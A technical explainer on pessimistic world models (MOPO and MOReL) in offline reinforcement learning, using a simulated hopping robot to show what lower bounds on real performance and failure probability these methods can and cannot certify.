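# Pessimistic world models as a template for safety certification

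## What is a pessimistic world model, and what would a safety certificate claim?

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A pessimistic world model is deliberately altered so that a system's score inside the model should not exceed its score in reality. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains decision-making systems on recorded experience alone. Its two best-known versions, MOPO and MOReL, both appeared in 2020 and were designed to stop a system from exploiting the model's mistakes. In theory, they also provide a lower bound on real performance before anyone has run the system in the world, much like a safety certificate.

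### A robot on one leg

In *Hopper*, a simulated practice task from the Gymnasium library, a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot has to hop forward without falling over. Its state consists of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques (twisting forces) at the three hinges. Every 0.008 seconds the controller picks an action, the simulator works out the next state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the hopper's forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the hopper falls, which means that its torso sinks to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise the episode runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

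A system's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may be random, giving each action a probability.

The formal name for the whole set-up is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. This is why the hopper's state includes velocities: a torso at 1.1 metres may be on its way up or down, and height alone does not settle which. The discount factor shrinks rewards that come later, so that the value of a policy is

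$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the average, over all the ways an episode can go, of the discounted sum of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. That last quantity serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the policy has to look.

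### Learning from a recording

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A simulated hopper can fall a hundred thousand times without hurting anyone, but a half-trained policy that treats patients or drives a car could harm people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version of the problem as finding the best possible policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without any further trials. Each transition contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward. In medicine, the recorded data would be past treatment histories, with the physicians' decisions as the actions.

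The new policy is meant to outperform the one that made the recording, so it has to behave differently, and it then reaches states that the recording does not contain. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result on imitation by Ross and colleagues. Suppose the trainer knows the right action for every recorded state, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the trainer can collect right actions for the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. For the 1,000-step hopper, the two differ by a factor of about a thousand. One early mistake can tip the robot into a lean that is not in the recording, where $\epsilon$ no longer describes its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

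A world model is one way to get more training out of the recording. The trainer fits a neural network to the recorded transitions to predict the next eleven numbers from the current eleven and the three torques. The policy can then practise on the network's predictions for as many simulated hops as computing power allows. But the fit only controls the error near the data. For a posture absent from the recording, the network still returns eleven numbers, with no sign that they are unreliable. Errors also compound, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.

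Training a policy in such a model makes the problem worse. Suppose the recording contains only gentle hops, and the network wrongly predicts that full torque at the foot during a steep lean throws the robot upright and forward. The training procedure searches for whatever scores highest, so it will find this move. If the network instead wrongly predicts a fall, the policy just learns to avoid the move. So even a model whose errors average to zero can produce policies that look much better than they are. When a policy or planner scores well in the model by relying on the model's errors, this is called model exploitation. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof that the naive procedure of fitting a model and then planning in it can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

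Fresh trials partly correct the problem, because the robot tries the move its model overrated, falls, and adds the fall to its data. Offline, the error isn't discovered until the policy is in use. Exploiting model errors is not always ruinous, though. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran a standard model-based method with no special safeguard on recorded data and found that it clearly outperformed a standard model-free method. That is encouraging for engineering, but it is little help to anyone who has to promise in advance how bad things could get.

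### Two kinds of uncertainty

To guard against exploitation, a builder needs some measure of how far to trust the model at each state and action. The source of a prediction's uncertainty matters. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili and is told that the word means either "head" or "tail" is as unsure of its meaning as of the coin toss. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but no further information would tell them how the coin will land.

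The hopper has both kinds of uncertainty. Gymnasium starts each episode with small random nudges to the robot's positions and velocities, and no amount of data would let a model predict the next nudge. Whether the robot can recover from a ten-degree lean at full speed has a definite answer, but a recording of gentle hops doesn't contain it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. The hopper's next position looks random if its state leaves out velocities, but most of that randomness disappears when they are included. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two groups of data points overlap on one feature but separate once a second is measured. They also divide epistemic uncertainty by its source. There may be too little data to pick out the best function from the family the modeller chose, or the family may not contain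 a good enough function. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use the term, notes that machine learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about the model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. More data of the same kind doesn't help when the family lacks a good enough function.

Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained separately on the same task, typically from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as a simple way to estimate the uncertainty in neural networks' predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) applied them to world models. In that work, each network predicts a spread of possible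 next states, which captures aleatoric uncertainty, and the ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to calculate both kinds of uncertainty for networks that predict future reward, and the same arithmetic applies to networks that predict states. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the noise levels that the networks predict. The epistemic estimate is the average squared distance between each network's central prediction and the group's mean. For example, suppose five networks predict the hopper's forward speed one step ahead. During an ordinary hop they predict 1.50, 1.51, 1.50, 1.49 and 1.50 metres per second, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. In an unfamiliar lean they predict 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The larger spread is a warning, but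 the calculation doesn't use the true speed, and five networks with similar training can agree on a wrong answer. Levine and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to be a consistent estimate of the model's error.

### Assuming the worst

A pessimistic world model uses a measure of its own uncertainty to predict the worst outcome wherever it is uncertain. A policy that still does well in the model should do at least as well in the real world as it does in the model.

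MOPO applies the rule by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and MOReL does so by treating unknown situations as permanent failure. Both methods stop rewarding the hopper's implausible recovery from a steep lean, provided the uncertainty estimate is high at that point.

That proviso matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning researchers had long used uncertainty estimates for the opposite purpose, to send a system towards unfamiliar states to learn about them. Levine and colleagues point out that exploration only requires the range of possibilities to include good behaviour, however much bad behaviour it also includes. Offline, the estimate has to show how far to trust the prediction, which is much harder. If the estimated uncertainty is too low, the policy can again exploit the model's errors, and if it is too high, the policy cannot improve on what the recording already contains. At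 the extreme, a builder could declare every state unknown and give every policy the worst possible score, which would be a true but useless lower bound.

Much of the testing in this field uses *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that pairs recorded datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators (mostly of robots) for testing the finished policy. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the hopper, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the total rewards at these two points as −20.27 and 3,234.3.

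### The four parts of a certificate

On D4RL, anyone can check a promised level of performance by running the policy in a simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulators to allow this, because trials on real systems are hard to standardise and they judged that estimates of a new policy's performance from old data alone were not yet reliable enough. A hospital or a carmaker wants the promise because running the policy to check it would be too risky.

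A safety certificate is a checkable claim that a system meets a stated requirement in the real world. It has four parts: the requirement, the system and conditions that the claim covers, the assumptions, and the probability that the claim is false.

For the hopper, the requirement might be that the robot falls in at most one episode in a thousand, or that its total reward averages at least 3,000. A policy can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A policy that hops at expert level but crashes halfway through every tenth episode averages roughly 3,070 points. A robot that stands motionless for eight seconds and never falls gets about 1,000.

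The claim covers only the specified system and conditions, such as a policy with frozen weights, a particular body and floor, and a range of starting positions. It doesn't cover the same hopper after its foot has worn down, because that is a different system. It also matters whether the claim holds on average over the conditions or in each of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who cares how reliable a test is in her own case, not across everyone who takes it. Similarly, a hopper can meet its target on average and still fall nearly every time it starts from one rare posture.

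A certificate's assumptions are the conditions that its claim depends on but that the certificate does not establish. One example would be that the recording came from the same robot. MOPO's central assumption is that there is a function that is never smaller than the model's true error at any state and action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis takes this function as given and that their implementation estimates the error using heuristics.

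The probability that the claim is false accounts for data that are unrepresentative by chance, and it is easy to confuse with the failure rate in the requirement. In "at most one fall in a thousand episodes, with 95% confidence", one in a thousand is the limit on how often the robot falls, while 95% means that the procedure behind the claim would issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty. The 95% is guaranteed only if all the assumptions hold.

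Kidambi and colleagues prove a result with all four parts for an idealised version of MOReL. The requirement is that the new policy's value be no more than a stated margin below the recorded policy's. The claim covers the MDP that produced the recording. It assumes, among other things, that the recorded episodes are independent and that every starting state, transition and state–action pair that can occur has at least some fixed probability above zero. The chance that the claim is false is at most a constant times $\delta$, a number the user picks, and a smaller $\delta$ requires more data.

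The required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the frequency of the rarest state–action pair in the recorded behaviour. If that pair takes up one ten-thousandth of the (discounted) time, the formula gives roughly a hundred million episodes, not counting a further constant and a logarithm. The hopper does not satisfy the assumptions, because its starting positions are drawn from a continuous range, where each single state has probability zero. The requirement is also only relative to the recorded policy. If that policy fell in every third episode, the new policy may do the same and the claim still holds. Three years later, *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) found no method that provably guarantees absolute performance regardless of the data.

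Guaranteed safe AI research aims to produce certificates for systems far more general than a hopping robot. Which of the four parts can pessimism supply for those systems and for the hopper?

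## How do MOPO and MOReL obtain a lower bound on real performance?

For the hopper, both methods produce the kind of number a certificate requires, a lower bound on the policy's average real-world reward, without moving the robot. They compare the policy's value in the learned model with its value in reality, bound the difference using the size of the model's errors, and penalize the policy for those errors.

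The real probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$ are $P(s,a)$, and the model's are $\hat P(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ has value $J(\pi)$ in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ in the model.

### MOPO: adding up one-step errors

A world model's errors compound over a run, so it isn't obvious how to add them up. Yu and colleagues use a lemma, adapted from earlier work, that splits the gap between $\hat J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ into one term per step. Suppose the hopper's policy runs inside the model for the first $j$ steps, and the real robot then takes over from the state the model reached. Let $W_j$ be the expected total reward of this hybrid run. When $j=0$, the whole run is real, so $W_0 = J(\pi)$. As $j$ grows, more of the run happens in the model, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat J(\pi)$. The gap is therefore the sum of the changes from each $W_j$ to $W_{j+1}$. This is a telescoping sum,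 in which everything between the two ends cancels.

The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ are alike except at one transition, where $W_{j+1}$ uses the model and $W_j$ uses the real world. Let $V(s)$ be the value that the policy would collect on the real robot from state $s$ onwards. The effect of that one transition is then $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}[V(s')].$$

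$G$ measures a prediction error in points of reward. In the earlier example, the model predicts that full torque in a steep lean throws the hopper upright, when in fact the hopper falls. If the real robot would earn 80 points from the upright posture and nothing after the fall, then $G$ is 80. If every simulated run reaches this lean at step 10, the error inflates the model's score by $0.99^{11} \times 80$, or about 72 points.

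Adding up the steps gives the telescoping lemma:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This equality is exact. The average on the right is over the situations that the policy reaches in the model, so a computer can generate them without the robot. But the computer can't calculate $G$, which depends on the real transitions and on the policy's real value afterwards.

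Yu and colleagues therefore replace $G$ with something larger that depends only on the model's error. If every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, no value can be further from zero than $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For any function with that limit, two similar distributions must give similar averages:

$$|G(s,a)| \le c \cdot d\big(\hat P(s,a), P(s,a)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap. For example, if a hop ends in a stumble 3% of the time and the model predicts 2%, then $d$ is 0.02, because the model's probability is one percentage point too low for stumbling and one too high for staying up.

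The real probabilities are still missing, and this is where MOPO's central assumption comes in: that the builder has an admissible error estimator, a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least $d$ everywhere. Given such a function, the builder subtracts a penalty from the reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c,$$

and leaves the model's transitions as they are. The policy's value with this reduced reward, $\tilde J(\pi)$, can't exceed its real value:

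$$\tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi).$$

The inequality holds for every policy at once, so the search for a high score has no exceptions to find.

A floor is not much use if it sits under a bad policy. Theorem 4.4 in the paper addresses that worry. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total discounted $u$ that a policy collects along its simulated runs, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised value. Then

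$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big].$$

The real value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised value, which is at least the penalised value of any other policy $\pi$. The penalised value of $\pi$ is its model value minus $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and its model value is at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below its real value. The real value of $\hat\pi$ is therefore at least the real value of $\pi$ minus $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. One $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the penalty, and the other is included because the model may underestimate the value of $\pi$.

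Yu and colleagues apply the theorem to the policy that made the recording. The model learned from that policy's behaviour, so $u$ should be small along its runs, and the new policy should do about as well or better. It should also do about as well as any other policy that stays where $u$ is small. However, the person who signs a certificate can compute only $\tilde J(\hat\pi)$, because the right-hand side contains the real values of untested policies.

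### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the known

Kidambi and colleagues sort state–action pairs into known and unknown instead of giving each one an error estimate. Their unknown state-action detector marks a pair as known if the builder can guarantee that the total variation distance between $\hat P(s,a)$ and $P(s,a)$ is at most a tolerance $\alpha$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. In the stumbling example it is 0.01, half of $d$. The detector marks every other pair as unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there.

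The pessimistic MDP copies the learned model for known state-action pairs. Any unknown pair leads to HALT, an extra state with no exit, where every step earns the worst possible reward, $-R_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the discounted return from HALT is −100.

Theorem 1 in the paper compares a policy's value in the pessimistic MDP, $J_p(\pi)$, with its real value, in both directions. Let $\rho_0$ and $\hat\rho_0$ be the real and the estimated distributions of starting states. The safe direction is

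$$J_p(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

which limits how far the model can flatter the policy. The other direction limits how far the model can undervalue it:

$$J_p(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big].$$

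The hitting time $T_U$ is the number of steps the policy takes in the real world before it first reaches an unknown pair. If it never reaches one, $T_U$ is infinite and the last term is zero.

MOReL's proof uses an imaginary intermediate world that has the HALT rule but follows the real transitions on known state-action pairs. If the same policy runs in the real world and the intermediate world with the same random draws, the two runs are identical until the first unknown pair. From then on, the intermediate run receives the worst possible reward forever, and the real run can't do worse. So the policy's value in the intermediate world is never above its real value, with no error term.

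The halfway world and the pessimistic model differ only in their starting states and on known pairs, where their predictions are within $\alpha$ of each other. Their random draws can therefore be matched so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the runs start together, they are still together after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step. Summing the expected difference over time gives the $\alpha$ term, and a mismatch in the starting states gives the other term.

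The hitting time is missing from the safe direction because reaching an unknown state-action pair can only lower the policy's score in the model. The hitting time affects how much the model can underestimate the policy's real performance. With rewards within ±1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the model can underestimate it by up to 181 points if the policy meets an unknown pair after 10 steps, up to 73 after 100 steps, and up to about 1.3 after 500 steps.

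Some loss of performance is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states with a reward at the far end. Each state has three actions, and the right one leads a step closer to the reward. The recording shows the right action only in the first and last states, so a learner that has only the recording must guess in between. The expected time to reach the reward by guessing grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In the worst case, therefore, no offline method can lose much less than the maximum their theory allows for MOReL.

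Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer penalty might be an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL would have ended the run. But both lower bounds depend on knowing an upper limit on the model's error. Each bound is certain to hold if its assumptions do.

### What an error of one percent costs

Suppose that all rewards lie within ±1 and that $\gamma$ is 0.99. Every policy's value then lies between −100 and 100. Suppose also that the builder can guarantee a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$ on the known region, which would be a very accurate model. The slack in the safe direction is

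$$\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0001} = 198.$$

A policy with a perfect score of 100 in the pessimistic MDP is therefore guaranteed a real value of at least −98, only 2 above the −100 that is guaranteed without a model.

The slack is so large because, with a 1% chance of error per step, the model is likely to diverge from the real world within about 100 steps, and the bound has to allow for the worst possible outcome from then on. The slack shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, so a slack of 2 points requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0001. A longer horizon requires an even smaller $\alpha$. For the hopper, 100 steps last 0.8 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which covers about eight seconds, keeping the slack at 1% of the range requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00001.

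Part of the 198 comes from rounding up in the proof. Kidambi and colleagues derive a tighter sum before reaching their formula, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ that sum is about 99.5. Using it would raise the perfect policy's floor to just above zero, which is a real improvement but still loses half the range. At $\alpha = 0.0001$ the tighter sum gives 1.96 and the formula gives 1.98, so a builder who wants a tight floor gains almost nothing from the tighter sum. Errors in the starting distribution lower the floor much less because they happen only once. A total variation distance of 0.01 there lowers it by 2 points.

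MOPO's penalty gives a similar result. Here $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99, so an estimated error of $u = 0.01$ subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, where the maximum is 1. For a policy that earns the maximum at every simulated step, this lowers the return from 100 to 1. MOReL's $\alpha = 0.01$ corresponds to $u = 0.02$, because $d$ is twice the total variation distance. The penalty is then 1.98 per step and the policy's lower bound is −98, exactly as in MOReL. MOPO has the advantage that $u$ can vary across states and actions. The full penalty applies only where the model is poor, whereas MOReL's slack applies the same worst-case $\alpha$ to the whole known region.

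The factor of two between $d$ and the total variation distance is easy to miss because Yu and colleagues' appendix treats them as the same quantity. A builder who estimated the total variation distance, the smaller of the two, would subtract only half of what the proof requires.

The hopper poses a more basic difficulty than finding a small enough $\alpha$. Once an episode has started, the simulator is deterministic, so a given posture and set of torques lead to one exact next state. The networks in both methods predict a bell curve around a central guess, and a bell curve gives zero probability to any single point. The total variation distance between the prediction and the truth is therefore 1, and $d$ is 2, whether the guess misses by a tenth of a millimetre or by a metre. An admissible $u$ would have to be 2 everywhere, giving a penalty of 198 per step, and a correct detector would mark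 every state-action pair as unknown. The hopper is typical in this respect. Lu, Ball and colleagues noted in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that offline work with learned models had so far considered only deterministic environments.

Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the predicted probability to turn it into the real distribution. If both the model and the world are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. The constant $c$ then becomes $L_v$, the fastest rate at which the policy's real value can change as the state changes. A small prediction error therefore incurs only a small penalty. However, the builder needs to know $L_v$, and Yu and colleagues concede that this extra assumption is "generally impossible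 to verify in our setting". They prefer total variation because it only requires bounded rewards.

The hopper task has no finite $L_v$ to put into the formula, because value drops abruptly at the tilt angle that ends the episode. With its torso tilted at 0.199 radians, the robot may still recover and collect hundreds of points, but at 0.201 radians the episode is over.

### What the programs compute instead

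Neither MOPO nor MOReL implements the error bound that its proof requires. MOPO trains seven networks and simulates with the five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a central prediction and a standard deviation, and $u$ is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to perform well in practice. They considered designing one with strong guarantees beyond the scope of their work.

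A predicted standard deviation is normally an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and Lu and colleagues label MOPO's penalty "Max Aleatoric". In a deterministic simulator the networks have no noise to learn, so the predicted spread mostly reflects how badly they fit the recorded data. The spread is useful near that data, but in postures far from it the same networks have to extrapolate the spread itself.

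The penalty weight $\lambda$ also no longer has the meaning it has in the proof, where it equals $\gamma c$. In the benchmark runs it was between 0.5 and 5, and for most tasks Yu and colleagues tried 1 and 5 and kept the value with the best final performance. These numbers aren't directly comparable with 99, because $u$ is now a standard deviation rather than a difference in probability. For the same reason, nobody can say whether $\lambda u$ is large enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight depends on how far their heuristic under- or overestimates the true error, which can't be determined from offline data alone. The simulated runs also differ from the theory, because they start from recorded states and last one or five steps, while the inequality concerns whole runs from the starting position.

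MOReL trains four networks and, for each state-action pair, measures the largest distance between any two of their central predictions. If the distance is above a threshold, MOReL classifies the pair as unknown. The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded data plus $\beta$ standard deviations, and Kidambi and colleagues tune $\beta$ for each dataset. This procedure doesn't use the tolerance $\alpha$. The threshold limits how much the networks may disagree, but no calculation converts that into a limit on their error.

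HALT is simpler in the code, too. The simulated run stops and the policy receives one large negative reward, which for the hopper is the lowest reward in the recording minus 50. Kidambi and colleagues chose such offsets from a list of four values. They set their hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment (here, the simulator), but did not use those runs for training. This was normal practice and is harmless in a simulator, but it defeats the purpose of a certificate, which is needed before a policy runs in the real environment.

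Lu and colleagues call the mismatch "a breakdown between theory and practice", and it has persisted beyond the original algorithms. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, combines the two forms of pessimism. Its model gives each possible transition an "energy", which is low for transitions that resemble the recording. The program cuts off a simulated run where the energy is too high, as in MOReL, and elsewhere subtracts a penalty based on ensemble disagreement, as in MOPO. The paper's theorem assumes that the penalty is a valid error bound inside the low-energy region. This assumption is weaker than MOPO's, which has to hold everywhere, and it is sensible to aim for because data are available in that region. It is still an assumption, however, and it also matters whether the energy threshold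 puts the edge of the region in the right place.

### What happened in the original experiments

Both methods worked well for training policies. Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five recordings for each. It had the best average result on 12 of the 20 combinations, while the next best algorithm led on five. One recording came from a half-trained hopper that averaged about 1,200 points. The policy MOReL trained on it scored 3,642, compared with 2,774 for the best earlier method. Without the pessimism, MOReL's policies were often as good as those of earlier methods. But on three of the four robots, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of further training, as expected if the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

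On the twelve D4RL tasks that both papers used, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL, 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, a method without a world model. The MOReL and MOPO scores aren't directly comparable because, as Lu and colleagues point out, MOReL's come from a later version of the recordings, which contains better behaviour. When Lu and colleagues tuned a MOPO-style method more thoroughly on the older version, its average rose to 65.2. Fang and colleagues list 70.3 for MOPO without explaining why it differs from the original figure. These averages depend on the data and settings as well as the form of pessimism, so they are weak evidence that stopping a run when the model is uncertain works better than reducing the reward.

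One of MOPO's results fits its theory poorly. The hopper's "medium-expert" recording combines a million steps from a fully trained policy with a million from a weaker one. MOPO scored 23.7 on it. MBPO, the earlier program that MOPO builds on, has no penalty and scored 56.0, though with a standard deviation of 34.5 across six runs. Simply imitating the recording scored 111.9. Imitating only a half-trained hopper, from a separate recording, scored 29.0, so MOPO probably did worse than the policies that produced its data.

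This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which a bad policy can also satisfy, but the reassurance from Theorem 4.4 failed in practice. The penalty may have been large along the recorded runs, the heuristic may have missed errors elsewhere, or training may not have found the best policy in the penalised model. Lu and colleagues' search suggests that the settings were a large part of the problem. Their version used the same type of penalty but with twelve networks, a weight of 39.08 and simulated runs of 43 steps, and it scored 105.8.

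MOPO did much better when the task required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah, a flat two-legged robot, learning to run, and changed the reward so that it also increased with height. Similarly, they took a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle. The table gives average total rewards, with standard deviations across runs.

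| Task | Best recorded run | MOPO | MOPO without its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 1,808.6 | 4,016.6 ± 144 | −980.8 ± 5,625 |
| Ant, 30° | 2,311.9 | 2,530.9 ± 137 | 18.6 ± 49 |
| Ant, 45° | 3,168.7 | 2,571.3 ± 598 | not tested |
| Ant, 60° | 1,953.7 | 840.5 ± 1,104 | not tested |
| Ant, 90° | 838.8 | −503.2 ± 803 | not tested |

The jumping policy scored more than twice as much as the best run in the recording. The penalty clearly helped, although MBPO also beat the recording on this task, with 2,971.4. On a more ordinary half-cheetah task, removing MOPO's penalty hardly changed the average (6,409.1 without it, 6,405.8 with it) but made the results vary far more from run to run. On the ant task, MOPO fell below the best recorded run as the new direction moved away from the recorded one, and then failed altogether. With an admissible penalty, the penalised score would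 have been no higher than the real one, which would have warned the builder. Yu and colleagues report only the real scores, so the table doesn't show whether their penalised scores fell that low.

Kidambi and colleagues came closer to testing the lower bound. For all four robots, they plotted the policy's value in the pessimistic MDP and in the real environment over the course of training. The two values rose together, and the pessimistic value never substantially exceeded the real one, as the lower bound in Theorem 1 predicts. This comparison is better evidence for a certificate than a benchmark score.

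Still, the curves cover only the policies that one training procedure passed through in particular runs, under settings that Kidambi and colleagues had chosen with the help of real trials. A different search might find a policy that exploits an error that all four networks share. The curves also show averages, which could hide occasional crashes.

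## What does the same construction say about the probability of failure?

A policy can have a high average return and still occasionally wreck the robot. With rewards within ±1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, as before, suppose that a reckless policy earns 1 on every step in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other episode it breaks the robot immediately and earns −1 on every step. Its value is $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 100 = 98$. A careful policy that earns 0.95 on every step and never breaks the robot has a value of 95. Even with a perfect model, MOPO and MOReL would both select the reckless policy.

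A floor under the average reward limits the probability of disaster, but only weakly. If an immediate disaster yields −100 and nothing yields more than 100, a policy with disaster probability $p$ can average at most $100 - 200p$. A floor of 98 therefore rules out any $p$ above 1%. To rule out any $p$ above one in a million, the floor must be 99.9998, which only a policy with nearly perfect rewards could reach. For the careful policy, a floor of 95 allows a disaster probability of up to 2.5%, although the true probability is zero.

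Discounting makes the problem worse by shrinking the penalty for late failures. A policy that is certain to break the robot at step 500 loses only $0.99^{500} \times 200$, or about 1.3 points, and scores 98.7. The builder could raise the breakage penalty to a million points, but the largest possible reward or penalty multiplies every error term in the return bounds, so the slack would grow along with the penalty.

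### Counting the unknown as failure

Leaving reward out and bounding the probability of failure directly is simpler. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with certain states counting as failure. Entering one ends the episode, and the controller has to avoid them using only recorded data. The planner learns a safety constraint along with the dynamics, but the paper states that this enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. A certificate therefore needs a bound that relates the probability of failure in the model to the probability of failure in the environment.

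MOReL's construction provides one if entering the unknown region also counts as failure. *EigenSafe* (2025), which presents a method that learns to assess safety from labelled failures, shows why it should. It states that the method may have trouble distinguishing safe regions from regions with little data, especially offline. A recording of gentle hops contains no falls from a steep lean only because it contains no steep leans.

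Let $p_H$ be the probability that the real robot fails within $H$ steps under a given policy. Let $\hat q_H$ be the probability that, in the model, the same policy fails or reaches an unknown state–action pair within $H$ steps. Then

$$p_H \le \hat q_H + H\alpha + D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is again the largest total variation error on the known region, and the last term is the error in the starting distribution.

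The argument adapts Kidambi and colleagues' proof for rewards, which couples the real system and the model by running them on matched random draws. Total variation is the smallest probability of disagreement that a coupling can achieve. With the best coupling, the runs therefore start in different states with probability $D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)$, and at each known pair they separate with probability at most $\alpha$.

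In any episode where the real robot fails, there is a first moment when it either fails or reaches an unknown pair. If the model's run has been identical up to that moment, it also fails or reaches the unknown pair then, so $\hat q_H$ includes the episode. Otherwise the runs diverged earlier, either at the start or at one of at most $H$ known pairs, which happens with probability at most $D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0) + H\alpha$. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives the bound.

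The builder can estimate $\hat q_H$ in simulation, without running the robot. If 10,000 fresh simulated episodes contain no failure and no unknown pair, $\hat q_H$ is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The bound also holds for every policy at once, so the builder can search for a policy that makes $\hat q_H$ small. But the model has to use the right definition of failure. This is easy for the hopper, because the task sets the height and tilt limits. If a network has to learn what counts as failure, the bound needs another term for the network's errors.

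### A thousand steps

A full hopper episode has $H = 1{,}000$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the term $H\alpha$ equals 1, so the bound is uninformative. Kidambi and colleagues' proof contains a slightly sharper expression, $1-(1-\alpha)^H$, which gives 63%, so a policy that never fails in the model might still fail in nearly two out of three real episodes.

A better proof cannot remove this slack. If a robot falls with probability 0.001 on every step and a model predicts no falls, the model's total variation error is only 0.001 per step, but the robot falls in 63% of its 1,000-step episodes. To reduce the slack to 0.001 for episodes of this length, the builder needs an $\alpha$ of 0.000001.

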